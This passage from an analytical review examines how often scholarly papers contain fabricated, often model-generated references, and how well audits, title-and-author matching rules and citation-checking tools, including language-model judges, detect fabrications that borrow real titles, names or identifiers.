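The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 the estimates were:

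| Source | Fabricated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The total of 146,932 for 2025 assumes that these trends continued to the end of the year and that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. If databases were slower to list the newest works, some of the increase would be genuine references. But the team accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented title that spreads from paper to paper could count as genuine. The number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because someone cited them has grown quickly since 2024, which also makes a reader's own search less reliable.

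The increase came mostly from papers with only a few unmatched references. These papers' senior authors tended to have published less than those of comparable papers, 62.1% less for arXiv papers. Yin's team suggests that such authors know the literature less well and find it harder to recognise a reference that doesn't exist.

### What moderation and peer review remove

Yin's team also measured how many fabrications survive two kinds of screening, the first of which is arXiv's moderation by volunteers and automated tools. Among the 30,981 rejected manuscripts the team examined, by August 2025, 2.2% of references did not exist, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references passed moderation.

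The 78.8% figure is weak evidence of how well fabrications withstand a check, because arXiv's moderators do not systematically examine bibliographies. They mostly stop false references by rejecting manuscripts that have other problems too.

In the second test, the team checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of those references were still there. Reviewers and editors may have caught some of the remaining 14.7%, but authors also drop references when they shorten or rewrite a paper. Estimating how much of the loss is due to checking would require comparing it with the share of genuine references that disappear during the same revisions.

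Prestigious journals did only somewhat better. Rates were clearly lower in the tenth of journals with the highest impact and clearly higher in the lowest tenth, but showed no consistent trend in between.

### Whose names appear in them

Authors named in nonexistent arXiv references are 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher's profile than authors named in genuine references, so many of the names are also invented. The real researchers they name are unusually prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references.

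This may be because models produce famous names more often, as one would expect from how they recall references, rather than because famous names help fabrications to pass. The audit offers some support for the first explanation. Papers with fabricated references also cite more prominent authors in their genuine references, probably because the same chatbots suggested many of those too. Checks that missed only the fakes with famous names would not explain this pattern.

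### Real titles with the wrong authors

An audit that searches only for titles counts a reference as genuine if its title is real, even if its authors are false. The finding that invented titles often come with invented names therefore doesn't cover fabrications that attach false details to a real title.

Yin's team considers such cases relatively minor, but they made up more than half of the hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed in computing education.

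*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), an audit of four computer science conferences, also counted references whose author lists were substantially wrong. It found at least two likely hallucinated references in about one in 20 of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. Xu and colleagues, who matched only titles, found at least one invalid reference in 1.61% of that year's papers across eight conferences, including these two. The broader definition in *Phantom References* probably explains part of the difference. False alarms may explain some of the rest, because Russinovich and colleagues relied on an automated web search, whereas Xu's team confirmed each case by hand.

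In a letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues audited about 2.5 million medical papers from PubMed Central, published from January 2023 to February 2026. Badalova and Mayr explain in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) that the team looked up each DOI or PubMed number and flagged a reference if the identifier's record did not match it and its title could not be found elsewhere. The audit confirmed 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

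Topaz's total for more than three years is half of Yin's estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Much of the gap must come from the method. Topaz's team could verify only references that had an identifier, about 97 million out of 126 million, and an invented paper often has none. Their audit is therefore better at finding hijacked identifiers than other inventions. They also estimated how many of the flagged references were actually false but not how many false ones they had missed, as the medical magazine Practical Neurology notes. Yin's estimate, by contrast, may include genuine works that are missing from the databases.

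### The missing comparison

All these audits count fabrications that nobody removed, and such counts reveal little about anchors if people seldom check. Let c be the chance that somebody checks a false reference and d the chance that the check exposes it. The share that passes is

1 − c · d

Suppose that anchors protect fabrications very well, so that a check exposes 95% of total inventions but only 60% of anchored fabrications. These percentages and the two levels of checking in the table are made up.

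| Chance of a check | Total inventions that pass | Anchored fabrications that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% |
| 80% | 24% | 52% |

With little checking, the two kinds go undetected almost equally often, even though the anchor makes a large difference to anyone who does check. A study would need to follow about 1,900 references of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the first row, but fewer than 50 of each for the difference in the second row.

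Anchors might also reduce c. If people check mainly what they doubt, as Ding and colleagues believe, a familiar name could make a search seem unnecessary. "Nobody checks" would then be partly an effect of the anchor rather than a competing explanation. The placeholders show that even an absurd name can get past reviewers, but two references are too few to show how often that happens.

No published study seems to report detection rates for anchored and unanchored fabrications among people who actually check references. İlter comes closest, having found nine chimeric references by reading doubtful entries after an automated comparison of authors had flagged only two of them. But that was a single researcher with an AI assistant, and nobody knows how many a typical reviewer would have found. To measure the rates, researchers would have to plant both kinds of fabrication in papers, record which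 references each reviewer looks up, and compare the reviewers' verdicts on only those references.

The bioRxiv data might already allow a rougher test. If real names make fabrications harder to catch during review, the false references that disappeared before publication should name real authors less often than the ones that were published.

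## Matching titles, authors and identifiers against databases

Reviewers look up few references, but a program can look up all of them. Most checking programs follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Extract the reference from the paper and split it into authors, title, venue, year and identifier.
2. Resolve the identifier, if there is one, to see which work it leads to.
3. Search bibliographic databases for the title.
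4. Score how similar the cited title is to the titles that come back.
5. Accept the reference if the best score reaches a threshold.
6. Compare the authors.

Some programs omit the last step or apply it only to doubtful cases. A different kind of anchored fabrication can pass at each step.

### Extracting the reference and resolving its identifier

Extraction is difficult because references come in many styles and programs that read PDF files often lose spaces and line breaks. *Source or It Didn't Happen* compares several ways of splitting the same references into fields. A parser with fixed rules got 85.6% of the author fields right, and a language model working from the same text got 98.2%. Extraction errors usually make a genuine reference look false. They let a fabrication pass only if they cause the program to skip the entry.

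The simplest way to test an identifier is to look it up and see whether it leads to a work. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tried this on 1,119 references, some genuine and the rest mostly altered on purpose. Looking up only the DOIs exposed 21.8% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the genuine ones. A hijacked identifier passes this test because it leads to a work. *CiteAudit* (2026), a collection of test references, warns that comparing text seldom exposes such an identifier, since the reference looks complete.

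To catch a hijacked identifier, a program must fetch the title registered under it and compare that with the cited title. This comparison works well on the 423 faulty citations that *CiteAnchor* uses for testing, all found in real papers. Two annotators could not trace 171 of these citations to any single real work. Of those 171, 39 had an arXiv number, and 35 of the numbers led to real papers, but none of the papers had the cited title.

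A mismatch doesn't prove that the cited work is invented. In the bibliographies İlter audited, 30 references to real works had an identifier belonging to some other work. An author can make this mistake by pasting the wrong DOI. A paper's title can also change, so İlter compared each cited title with both the first and the latest title on arXiv.

Some fabricated references have the right identifier. Two that İlter found give the correct arXiv number of the paper they distort. A program that checks only the identifier finds a real paper on the right subject and accepts the reference.

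### Searching for the title

Databases contain invented works too, so a search for an invented title can find a match. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", supposedly by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang at ACL 2024, a leading computational linguistics conference. A program that relies on Google Scholar will find a perfect match for both the title and the authors.

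Xu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a 2024 computer security paper cites an article on detecting tampered computer chips. The article appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. The cited volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and the journal's archive has no such article.

Ordinary web pages can mislead a program in the same way. One reference in *CiteAnchor*'s collection is to "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", by "Chen Zhu et al.", with an arXiv number that belongs to a study of search engines. Three other checking methods accepted it, and one cited as evidence a web page that repeated the title and authors. A search therefore has to find a record of the work itself, such as a publisher's page, because a page that merely cites the work doesn't prove that it exists.

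### Measuring the similarity of titles

Databases return near matches as well as exact ones, so the program must measure how close each one is. It usually starts with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other. "Deep leaning" becomes "Deep learning" with one insertion, so the distance is 1.

Sakai and colleagues convert the distance into a similarity by dividing it by the length of the longer title:

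similarity = 1 − d / max(|a|, |b|)

where d is the distance and |a| and |b| are the numbers of characters in the two titles. The misprint scores 1 − 1/13, or 92%.

Another common formula divides by the combined length:

similarity = 1 − d′ / (|a| + |b|)

Here d′ is the Indel distance, which counts a substitution as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. The misprint now scores 1 − 1/25, or 96%.

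The two are easy to confuse. Sakai and colleagues use RapidFuzz, a free software library for comparing text, whose "ratio" function computes the second formula. RapidFuzz's *Levenshtein* module can compute either distance, depending on the weight given to substitutions. Two programmers using the same library and threshold could therefore accept different references.

The choice decides the fate of one of İlter's fabrications. "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" is a real paper by Madaan and colleagues. A survey cites it with invented authors and the extra words "with GPT-4" in the title. If the words simply follow the real title, it grows from 52 to 63 characters, and the two formulas give

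1 − 11/63 = 82.5%

1 − 11/(52 + 63) = 90.4%

İlter's threshold was 85%, so the fabricated title fails under the first formula and passes under the second. At that threshold, a 52-character title can gain up to 9 characters and still pass under the first formula, and up to 18 under the second. İlter describes the measure only as a "Levenshtein similarity ratio", but the reference went to manual review, which suggests that the program used the first formula.

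The stricter formula doesn't solve the problem, though. Semantic Scholar listed a genuine paper by Ni and Li as "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", without the last three words, "language generation tasks". Sakai and colleagues found a published paper that cites it in this form. The shortened title scores 69.8% against the full title under the first formula and 82.2% under the second. Both scores are lower than those of the Self-Refine fabrication, so any threshold low enough to accept this genuine reference would also accept the fabricated one. Checking the author names distinguishes the two, since Ni and Li did write their paper.

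A small edit can also change what a title is about, so İlter accepted a match only if every substantive word of five or more letters in the cited title had a close counterpart in the database's title.

### Where the 0.9 threshold came from

Xu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 because it corresponds to a difference of one or two words in a long title. When they tested it, 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, mostly because of misprints and extraction errors, compared with 50.3% of references written by language models. Sakai and colleagues use the same threshold, and *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), a toolkit that also matches titles only, adopted it from both teams.

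The first percentage is good evidence that the threshold seldom rejects genuine references. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xu and colleagues used the same threshold to decide which model-written references were invalid. The share below it was therefore bound to be close to their overall rate of invalid references, which is also 50.3%. Checks by hand provide better evidence. Of 400 model-written references that the program had rejected, 392 were invalid, and all 400 in a sample of accepted ones were valid.

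The results were less clear-cut for published papers, where fabrications are rare. The program flagged 2,530 references in these papers, of which 1,301 were valid, 490 were websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. One invalid reference had the right authors and conference for a real paper, but its title was shortened and altered to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR".

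The team also checked 400 of the accepted references in published papers and found no invalid ones. Missed errors are therefore uncommon, but a sample of 400 is too small to show how many there are in total. The true share could still be as high as about 0.7%, or some 16,000 in a collection of 2.2 million references, far more than the 739 the team confirmed.

A title threshold also doesn't detect false authors. Xu and colleagues deliberately left authors out of their matching rule because they were looking for untraceable works. In the audit by Denny and colleagues, one reference credits "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, who did not write it. The reference still counts as valid under Xu and colleagues' rule, and it passes the first five steps of the procedure.

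Citations that give a real title with the wrong authors may be common. In *CiteAnchor*'s collection, 252 of the 423 faulty citations point to an identifiable work, and 185 of those are wrong only in the authors. Checking titles alone would miss all 185, or 44% of the collection. Some of these may be human mistakes, because the collection includes any substantive error.

### Comparing authors

Denny and colleagues did compare cited authors with recorded ones. Of 113,588 references from computing education papers, they linked 39,620, by DOI or title, to a record in the digital library of the ACM, a large computing society. A program flagged 1,278 of these because the two author lists overlapped too little. In 450 cases the program had linked the reference to the wrong work, usually one with a similar title. The team examined the other 828 by hand.

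Comparing titles alone would have missed 17 of the audit's 30 confirmed fabrications. Seven of those 17 also named at least one correct author. But comparing authors produced 1,278 alarms, at most 30 of which could have been fabrications.

Most apparent conflicts had an innocent cause. One ACM record had turned the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar". Some references left out authors, including one that listed only four of the six authors of a brain-imaging study. Nicknames and transliterations also cause apparent conflicts, so *Source or It Didn't Happen* puts variants such as "Kate" for "Katherine" in a separate category for a person to examine.

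A looser comparison reduces the false alarms but lets some fabrications through. A reference in *CiteAnchor*'s collection names ten authors for ATOM3D, a set of machine learning tasks about molecules. The first and last are correct, but seven of the ten are not among the paper's 13 authors. A program that compares only first authors would accept this reference.

Comparing only surnames has a similar weakness. İlter found a reference that credits Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen with an article called "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases". The 2022 article it resembles has a different title and appeared in another journal. Its first three authors are Schramowski, Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen, so all three surnames match.

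### İlter's re-audit of 50 surveys

İlter's audit shows how the whole procedure performs on published work. He examined 50 surveys of language model research posted on arXiv between September 2025 and January 2026. That January he reported that 17% of their citations could not be traced, but in November he withdrew the figure and published a second audit of the same surveys.

This time he read the bibliographies from the papers' typesetting source files, which avoids most extraction errors. The bibliographies contained 9,281 references. He set aside 269 that were websites, software and the like or that the program could not check, which left 9,012 scholarly references.

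The program resolved each identifier and searched for titles in Crossref and OpenAlex. It counted a title similarity of at least 85% as a match and one between 50% and 85% as a partial match.

| Result of the first pass | References | Fabrications found later |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 8,645 | Not reviewed |
| Real work with a faulty identifier | 41 | None reported |
| Partial match | 277 | 8 |
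| Not found, or identifier of another work and title not found | 49 | 5 |

İlter then reviewed the 326 references in the last two rows, with help from an AI assistant. He classed 13 as fabricated, or 0.14% of the checkable references (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Nine were chimeric. He could not trace the other four to any publication. One of these four was a software demonstration credited to "The AI Guy".

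The real elements helped these references get past the program. If all 13 had been entirely invented, with unfamiliar titles, they should have ended up among the 49 most suspicious references, where one in ten was fabricated. Instead, eight had titles similar enough to real ones to be among the 277 partial matches, where about one in 35 was fabricated. An auditor who checked only the 49 would have missed most of the fabrications and found mainly genuine works.

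İlter had added an author comparison for this reason. The program searched for the title most similar to each of the 326 references and compared the surnames of that paper's first three authors with the cited ones. It marked 67 references as likely chimeras, but these included only two of the nine chimeric references. Five others had titles so altered that the search no longer found the original paper, so there were no authors to compare. In the remaining two, the authors matched well enough for the program to treat the reference as a variant title. İlter found those seven by reading the entries.

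Eleven of the 13 fabrications come from two surveys, and 46 of the 50 surveys have none. One survey adds two invented co-authors to its reference for a real paper, CodeMixBench, and lists them again in a reference for a work İlter found no trace of. He says this makes independent human errors a less plausible explanation, though it doesn't prove that a language model wrote the references.

The rate of 0.14% should be read as a minimum. The program accepted 8,645 references because their titles matched. It did not compare their authors, and İlter did not review them. It would have accepted a reference like the one that credits "Programming Is Hard" to Weintrop, Krishnamurthi and Fox. References of this kind made up more than half of the fabrications Denny and colleagues confirmed, so the surveys may well contain more than 13 fabrications. İlter also judged 280 of the 326 references without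 a separate search, and no second person checked his verdicts.

### The REPE reference, element by element

One of the nine chimeric references is to a paper on REPE, a method for helping computers understand requests in several languages. REPE is real, but almost all the other details in the reference are wrong.

| Element | In the reference | In the real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Main title | "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment" | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners" |
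| Subject in the title | "Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" | "Cross-Lingual SLU" |
| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Venue | EMNLP 2024, main proceedings | ACL 2024, short papers |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 |
| DOI | Right form and publisher's prefix for EMNLP | A different DOI |

The invented title describes the real paper's subject in other words. SLU stands for spoken language understanding, and its two standard tasks are intent detection (working out what a speaker wants) and slot filling (picking out details such as a date or a city). The phrase "Prediction-Level Alignment" appears in both titles, but near the end of the real one. A specialist might recognise the paper from the invented title. An edit-distance score compares characters in order, so it captures little of the resemblance.

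A program can't resolve this from the author names either. One of the three cited surnames, Chen, matches the third author of the real paper, but the name is so common that the match could easily be a coincidence.

The paper could plausibly have appeared at either EMNLP or ACL, both large computational linguistics conferences. The DOI looks right because all of the publisher's DOIs begin with the same prefix. Someone who checks only that REPE exists, that EMNLP took place in 2024 and that the DOI has the usual form will find nothing wrong. To find the error, the checker has to compare all elements of the reference with the record of one paper.

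### How the first version arrived at 17%

İlter's first audit took its references from PDF files, and extraction errors produced most of its result. It collected 5,514 supposed citations and classed 939 as "phantoms". When he traced these back to the source files, 652 matched references that the new program verified automatically, and another 79 matched other references that were not fabricated. The remaining 208 matched no reference and seem to have been fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. None of the 939 was among the 13 fabrications.

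One fault was that the rule for recognising DOIs allowed letters, dots, colons and slashes to continue a DOI indefinitely. When the PDF conversion dropped the space after a DOI, the rule included the text that followed, and the resulting string did not resolve. This happened in 116 of the 154 citations flagged as broken links in the first audit. Another 33 had DOIs with missing endings.

The first program also failed to read any citations from 16 of the 50 surveys, which contain a third of all the references and nine of the 13 fabrications. The first audit therefore flagged hundreds of genuine works and did not check most of the fabricated ones.

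Other programs can have the same faults as İlter's. A broken DOI looks like an invented one, and a fragment of a table looks like a work that nobody can find. Xu and colleagues also read PDF files, but they filtered out extraction errors and checked every remaining flag by hand. İlter now recommends reading source files where they exist, and otherwise reporting extraction failures separately and checking a sample of the flags.

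### What a sound match check requires

A match check must compare all the fields with the record of a single work. Because records are often incomplete, each comparison needs three possible results: match, conflict or missing. Both *CiteAnchor* and *Source or It Didn't Happen* use this scheme. Let t(w) and a(w) be the results for the title and authors when the program compares the reference with the record of a work w. A reasonable rule is to accept the reference if

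∃w [t(w) = match ∧ a(w) = match ∧ no field conflicts with w]

Under this rule, a missing page number doesn't count against a reference, but invented authors do, even when the title matches exactly. The program has to apply the rule to every reference, including those whose title or identifier already matches. It also has to allow for legitimate differences between versions, because a preprint and the later journal article often have different years and venues.

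If the program can't accept the reference, it should say why:

| Outcome | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The program finds the cited work or identifier, but a field contradicts the record | The reference or the record is wrong |
| Not found | Every search finished and no record fits | The work is invented or missing from the databases |
| Not checked | A search failed, or the entry was unreadable | Nothing |

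If a checker treats the last two outcomes as one, it can mistake a busy server for evidence of fabrication. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a program that scores each reference out of 100 and labels anything below 60 "likely hallucinated". When Semantic Scholar limits the program's requests or returns an empty answer, the reference scores zero. A genuine reference can therefore pass one day and fail the next. İlter's second pass left 23 references "not checked", and none was a fabrication.

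Even with separate outcomes, someone must decide how strict each comparison should be. If every author's name must match, the check will catch the false names in the ATOM3D reference, but it will also flag genuine papers with misspelled or missing authors. *CiteAnchor* tries to reduce these false alarms by consulting a primary source, such as arXiv or Crossref, before it treats a mismatch as a conflict. It counts extra authors as a conflict only if two independent records omit them, so an invented co-author may pass when only one record of the paper exists.

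The same choice arises with databases. Suppose three databases each contain 95% of genuine works and their gaps are unrelated. A program that flags a reference if any database lacks it will wrongly flag 14% of genuine works. If it flags only references that all three lack, it will wrongly flag one in 8,000, though the real rate would be higher because some kinds of work are missing from all of them. Kim and colleagues recommend the second rule, with a person reviewing the works that only one database lacks. But under that rule, a single contaminated database is enough to let a fabrication through, as Google Scholar's entry for the nonexistent jailbreaking paper would.

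Fabrications are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine references in İlter's surveys would raise about 90 false alarms, compared with 13 known fabrications.

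## What citation-checking tools catch and miss

Some available tools have raised false alarms at rates far above 1%. In July 2026 Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and judged 33 faulty.

| Tool | What it compares | Where it looks | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
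| RefChecker | Title, authors, venue, year, identifiers | Five databases, then a web search for doubtful cases | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | Title, authors, journal, year, DOI | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | Title, authors, DOI, arXiv number | Eight databases and a web search | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | Title, authors, year, agreement between databases | Four databases | 73% | 75% |
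| HalluCiteChecker | Title | Local copies of three computer science collections | 55% | 28% |

The last two columns have to be read together, because a tool that flagged all 104 references would have caught every faulty one. HalRef flagged genuine references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags didn't help identify faulty references in this test.

"Faulty" is also a broad category here that includes wrong venues, incorrect DOIs and wrong publication statuses, which are mistakes people make even without a language model. 26 of the 33 faulty references come from a single document, so a tool that had trouble reading that file would do badly overall.

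### Why the tools differ

The matching rule seems to explain more of the differences than the databases do. HalluCiteChecker produced the fewest false alarms, even though it searches the narrowest set of databases, which should produce the most. It also missed the most faulty references. Both results make sense because it compares only titles, so it can't catch a wrong author or DOI, or raise a false alarm over those fields. RefChecker and CheckIfExist compare more fields, so they have more chances both to find real errors and to flag harmless differences.

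HalRef's poor result may come from errors in extracting the references. It is designed for either a bibliography file or a PDF in the two-column layout of computational linguistics conferences, and it could parse other layouts incorrectly.

Badalova and Mayr blame false alarms on extraction errors, gaps in databases and limits on automated searches, but they did not count how many each one caused. Hallucinator's developers did. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, ran their tool on 50 of the NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had found fabrications. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and they looked up each of the 172 by hand. They confirmed 107 as hallucinated and sorted the 65 false alarms by cause:

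- Extraction failed in 32 cases, for example when the program read an author's name as part of the title.
- Author lists differed for an innocent reason in 23 cases. Some references credit the technical report on GPT-4 to OpenAI, for example, while the database lists individual people.
- In ten cases none of the sources had the work.

Gaps in the databases caused only about 15% of the false alarms. The 65 false alarms were only 2.6% of the genuine references, compared with 39% for the same tool in Badalova and Mayr's test. AI papers mostly cite work that Hallucinator's databases cover well, which probably explains part of the difference. The developers were also testing their own program, though on papers from a field they had not tuned it for.

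Such gaps may also come partly from differences in what counts as a flag. RefChecker reports errors and warnings separately. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), an unrelated study of a Claude model, describes running RefChecker on 26 entries of its own bibliography. The tool reported no errors and 19 warnings, all for harmless differences such as a preprint that had since appeared at a conference. RefChecker therefore raised no false alarms if only errors count, but 19 if warnings do too. Badalova and Mayr do not specify whether they counted warnings.

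### What a flag is worth when fabrications are rare

About a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test were faulty. In published papers the share is far smaller, and this changes what a flag means. Let π be the share of references that are fabricated, d the share of fabrications that a tool catches and f the share of genuine references that it flags. The proportion of flags that are correct is then

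πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

İlter found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references in AI surveys, a fabrication rate (π) of 0.0014. At its rates from the five-tool test, RefChecker would produce about 13 correct flags and 4,560 false alarms on those surveys, so about one flag in 360 would be correct. HalluCiteChecker would produce about seven correct flags and 2,530 false alarms.

These numbers show why a tool that looks good in a balanced test can be useless in practice, but they are a poor forecast of RefChecker's actual performance. The test included only 71 genuine references, so RefChecker's true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 39% to 62%, even for the same kind of documents. İlter's own program, which read typesetting source files, left only 326 references for him to review. The 97% detection rate covers all faulty references, including those with ordinary mistakes, so the rate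 for fabrications alone may be different.

RefChecker's developers report figures incompatible with a 51% rate. In their audit of conference papers, Russinovich and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong. They ignored differences in venue and year and minor variations in names. Usually less than 1% of references met this definition. That 1% includes false alarms, so at the same rate İlter's surveys would have at most about 90 of them. One of the audit's scans cost about four cents per paper.

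The same calculation for Hallucinator gives about 3,550 false alarms at the rate Badalova and Mayr measured and about 230 at its developers' rate. Even the lower number is roughly 20 false alarms for every fabrication. Whether that is tolerable depends on how fast a person can clear them. Stringhini and Blackburn say they sorted through their 172 flags in minutes because the tool provides a ready-made Google Scholar search for each one.

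### Altered copies of real references

To find out which errors a tool can detect, researchers need fabrications whose faults they know. *CiteAudit* makes them by taking a real reference and changing one part of it:

- In 1,000 references it changes the title, by swapping a technical term for a related one, rewording the whole title, or having a language model invent a new title on the same subject.
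- In another 1,000 it changes the authors, by adding an invented name, deleting a real one, altering names or replacing the entire list.
- In 500 it changes the venue, the year or the identifier.

Everything else is unchanged, so each of these 2,500 items is an anchored fabrication with a known anchor. The collection also has 3,586 unaltered references. It includes a second set from real manuscripts, with 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones.

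*CiteAudit* gives each tool only one combined score for all 2,500 items, so it doesn't allow a comparison of the three kinds of alteration, which would show directly whether a real title makes a fabrication harder to detect than real authors do. It does allow a comparison of altered references with naturally occurring errors.

| Checker | Altered references caught | Genuine flagged, same set | Real faulty references caught | Genuine flagged, same set |
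|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67% | 26% | 20% | 26% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 51% | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 11% | 18% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the first set, which are clean database records, but almost half of those in the second, which come from real manuscripts. References in manuscripts are often incomplete or oddly formatted, which could explain the difference. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised far fewer false alarms on the manuscripts than on the database records.

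Some of the reported drop in performance occurred because faulty references make up only 14% of the second set, compared with 41% of the first. Gemini 3 Pro caught the same share of faulty references and flagged the same share of genuine ones in both sets. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, still fell from 79% to 46% because the second set has proportionally more genuine references to flag by mistake.

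Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and Gemini each flagged genuine references at rates that differed by less than 0.04 percentage points between the two sets, though separate samples of this size would normally differ by about one point through chance alone. *CiteAudit* presents a similar match in GPTZero's detection rates as evidence that its altered references are realistic. Unless the close agreement is explained, someone else needs to repeat the comparison before it can support that conclusion.

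*CiteAudit*'s own system performs best in the table, but its design has two weaknesses involving anchors. The model that gives the final verdict receives the title, authors, venue and year but not the identifier, so a hijacked DOI on an otherwise correct reference should get through. The system also stores verified references and immediately accepts any new one whose cosine similarity to a stored one is above 0.92. An altered reference to a well-known paper could pass if the system had already verified the genuine one.

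A 5% false-alarm rate is low compared with those of the other tools, but in İlter's surveys it would still mean clearing about 460 wrongly flagged genuine references.

### A test with nothing but fabrications

*Hallucination Detector* reports how a free tool on AtomGPT.org, a website for materials scientists, handled the 100 references in GPTZero's NeurIPS list. The tool finds the closest paper in Semantic Scholar and computes

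score = 0.60t + 0.25a + 0.15v

where t, a and v measure how well the title, authors and venue match, each from 0 to 100. A reference with a score of 80 or more is "verified", one from 60 to 79 is "partial", and anything lower is "likely hallucinated". The tool classed 66 of the 100 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial, and it verified six.

All six citations had titles that matched a real paper's almost perfectly, with scores of 93 or more. In two of them most or all of the authors matched as well, and in another two only a third did. In the last two the program had failed to extract any authors. When a field is missing, the formula uses the title score in its place, so a convincing title also counts as evidence for the authors.

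The weights make such misses predictable. If the title is exactly right and the venue is right or missing, the score is 75 + 0.25a, where a is the percentage of correct authors, so one correct author in five is enough to reach 80. "Fast inference from transformers via speculative decoding", with one correct surname out of three, would score 83.3. Two of the six missed references have exactly this score, and this reference may be one of them.

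The 28 partial matches averaged 94 for title and 8 for author. Most pair a near-copy of a real title with the wrong authors, and a check of titles alone would have accepted many of them. The tool detected the author mismatches, but its "partial match" label leaves the user to decide whether a reference is real, and a genuine reference with a messy database record could get the same label.

*Hallucination Detector* counts the partial matches as detections, which gives a detection rate of 94%. The test included only fabricated references, so it can't show how many genuine ones the tool would also have failed to verify. A failed search improves the result, because it gives a score of zero, which is the right answer for every reference in the test.

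The paper also notes that its counts of 66 and 28 are close to Ansari's 66 total fabrications and 27 partial ones. But it includes no check of whether these are the same references, so the similar totals are weak evidence that either classification is right.

Hallucinator did slightly better on the same list. By the time Stringhini and Blackburn tested it, authors had corrected 26 of the 100 references in their published papers. The tool caught 71 of the remaining 74 and misread the titles of the other three. It also found 36 hallucinated references in these papers that GPTZero had not listed.

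### Partly correct references

Two small pilot studies looked at references that mix true and false details. Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, collected about 200 references from three chatbots and labelled each one valid, partially valid or hallucinated. Their program first looks for an exact match of title and first author, then for similar titles, and finally has a small language model compare the reference with the closest candidates.

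The exact lookup found about 65% of the hallucinated references but missed several partly correct ones. This was foreseeable, because a reference with the right title, the right first author and invented co-authors passes the first stage and is never checked by the later ones. Searching for similar titles raised the detection rate to about 75% but caused some false alarms. With the language model, about 80% of the flags were correct.

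These gains are less certain than they sound. Judging by the hallucination rates the study gives for each chatbot, the sample contained only about 25 to 33 hallucinated references, so an improvement from 65% to 75% means about three more were caught. The 80% can't be compared with the other two figures because it is a share of flags rather than a share of hallucinations.

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* proposes a method for examiners that uses an ordinary chatbot. The examiner first asks whether each cited work exists, then asks the chatbot to compare the authors, year, venue and pages, and finally checks a sample of the cited passages. The team tested the first two stages on 100 citations from student dissertations, including ten invented works and ten real works with corrupted details. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten invented works. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing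 one whose title closely resembled a real publication's.

Ten cases are too few to rank the two models. The paper says only that Claude caught "several" of the corrupted references, and it does not report how many of the 80 genuine ones either model flagged.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge a reference from memory. Kim and colleagues tested twelve models this way on the 1,119 references they had used to test DOI lookups, a little over half of which are faulty.

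Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the faulty references and flagged 5% of the genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% but also flagged 70% of the genuine ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance, catching just over 90% and wrongly flagging about 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags were the most reliable, but if 2% of references were faulty, only about one in six of its flags would be correct. In a smaller trial, rephrasing the instructions changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

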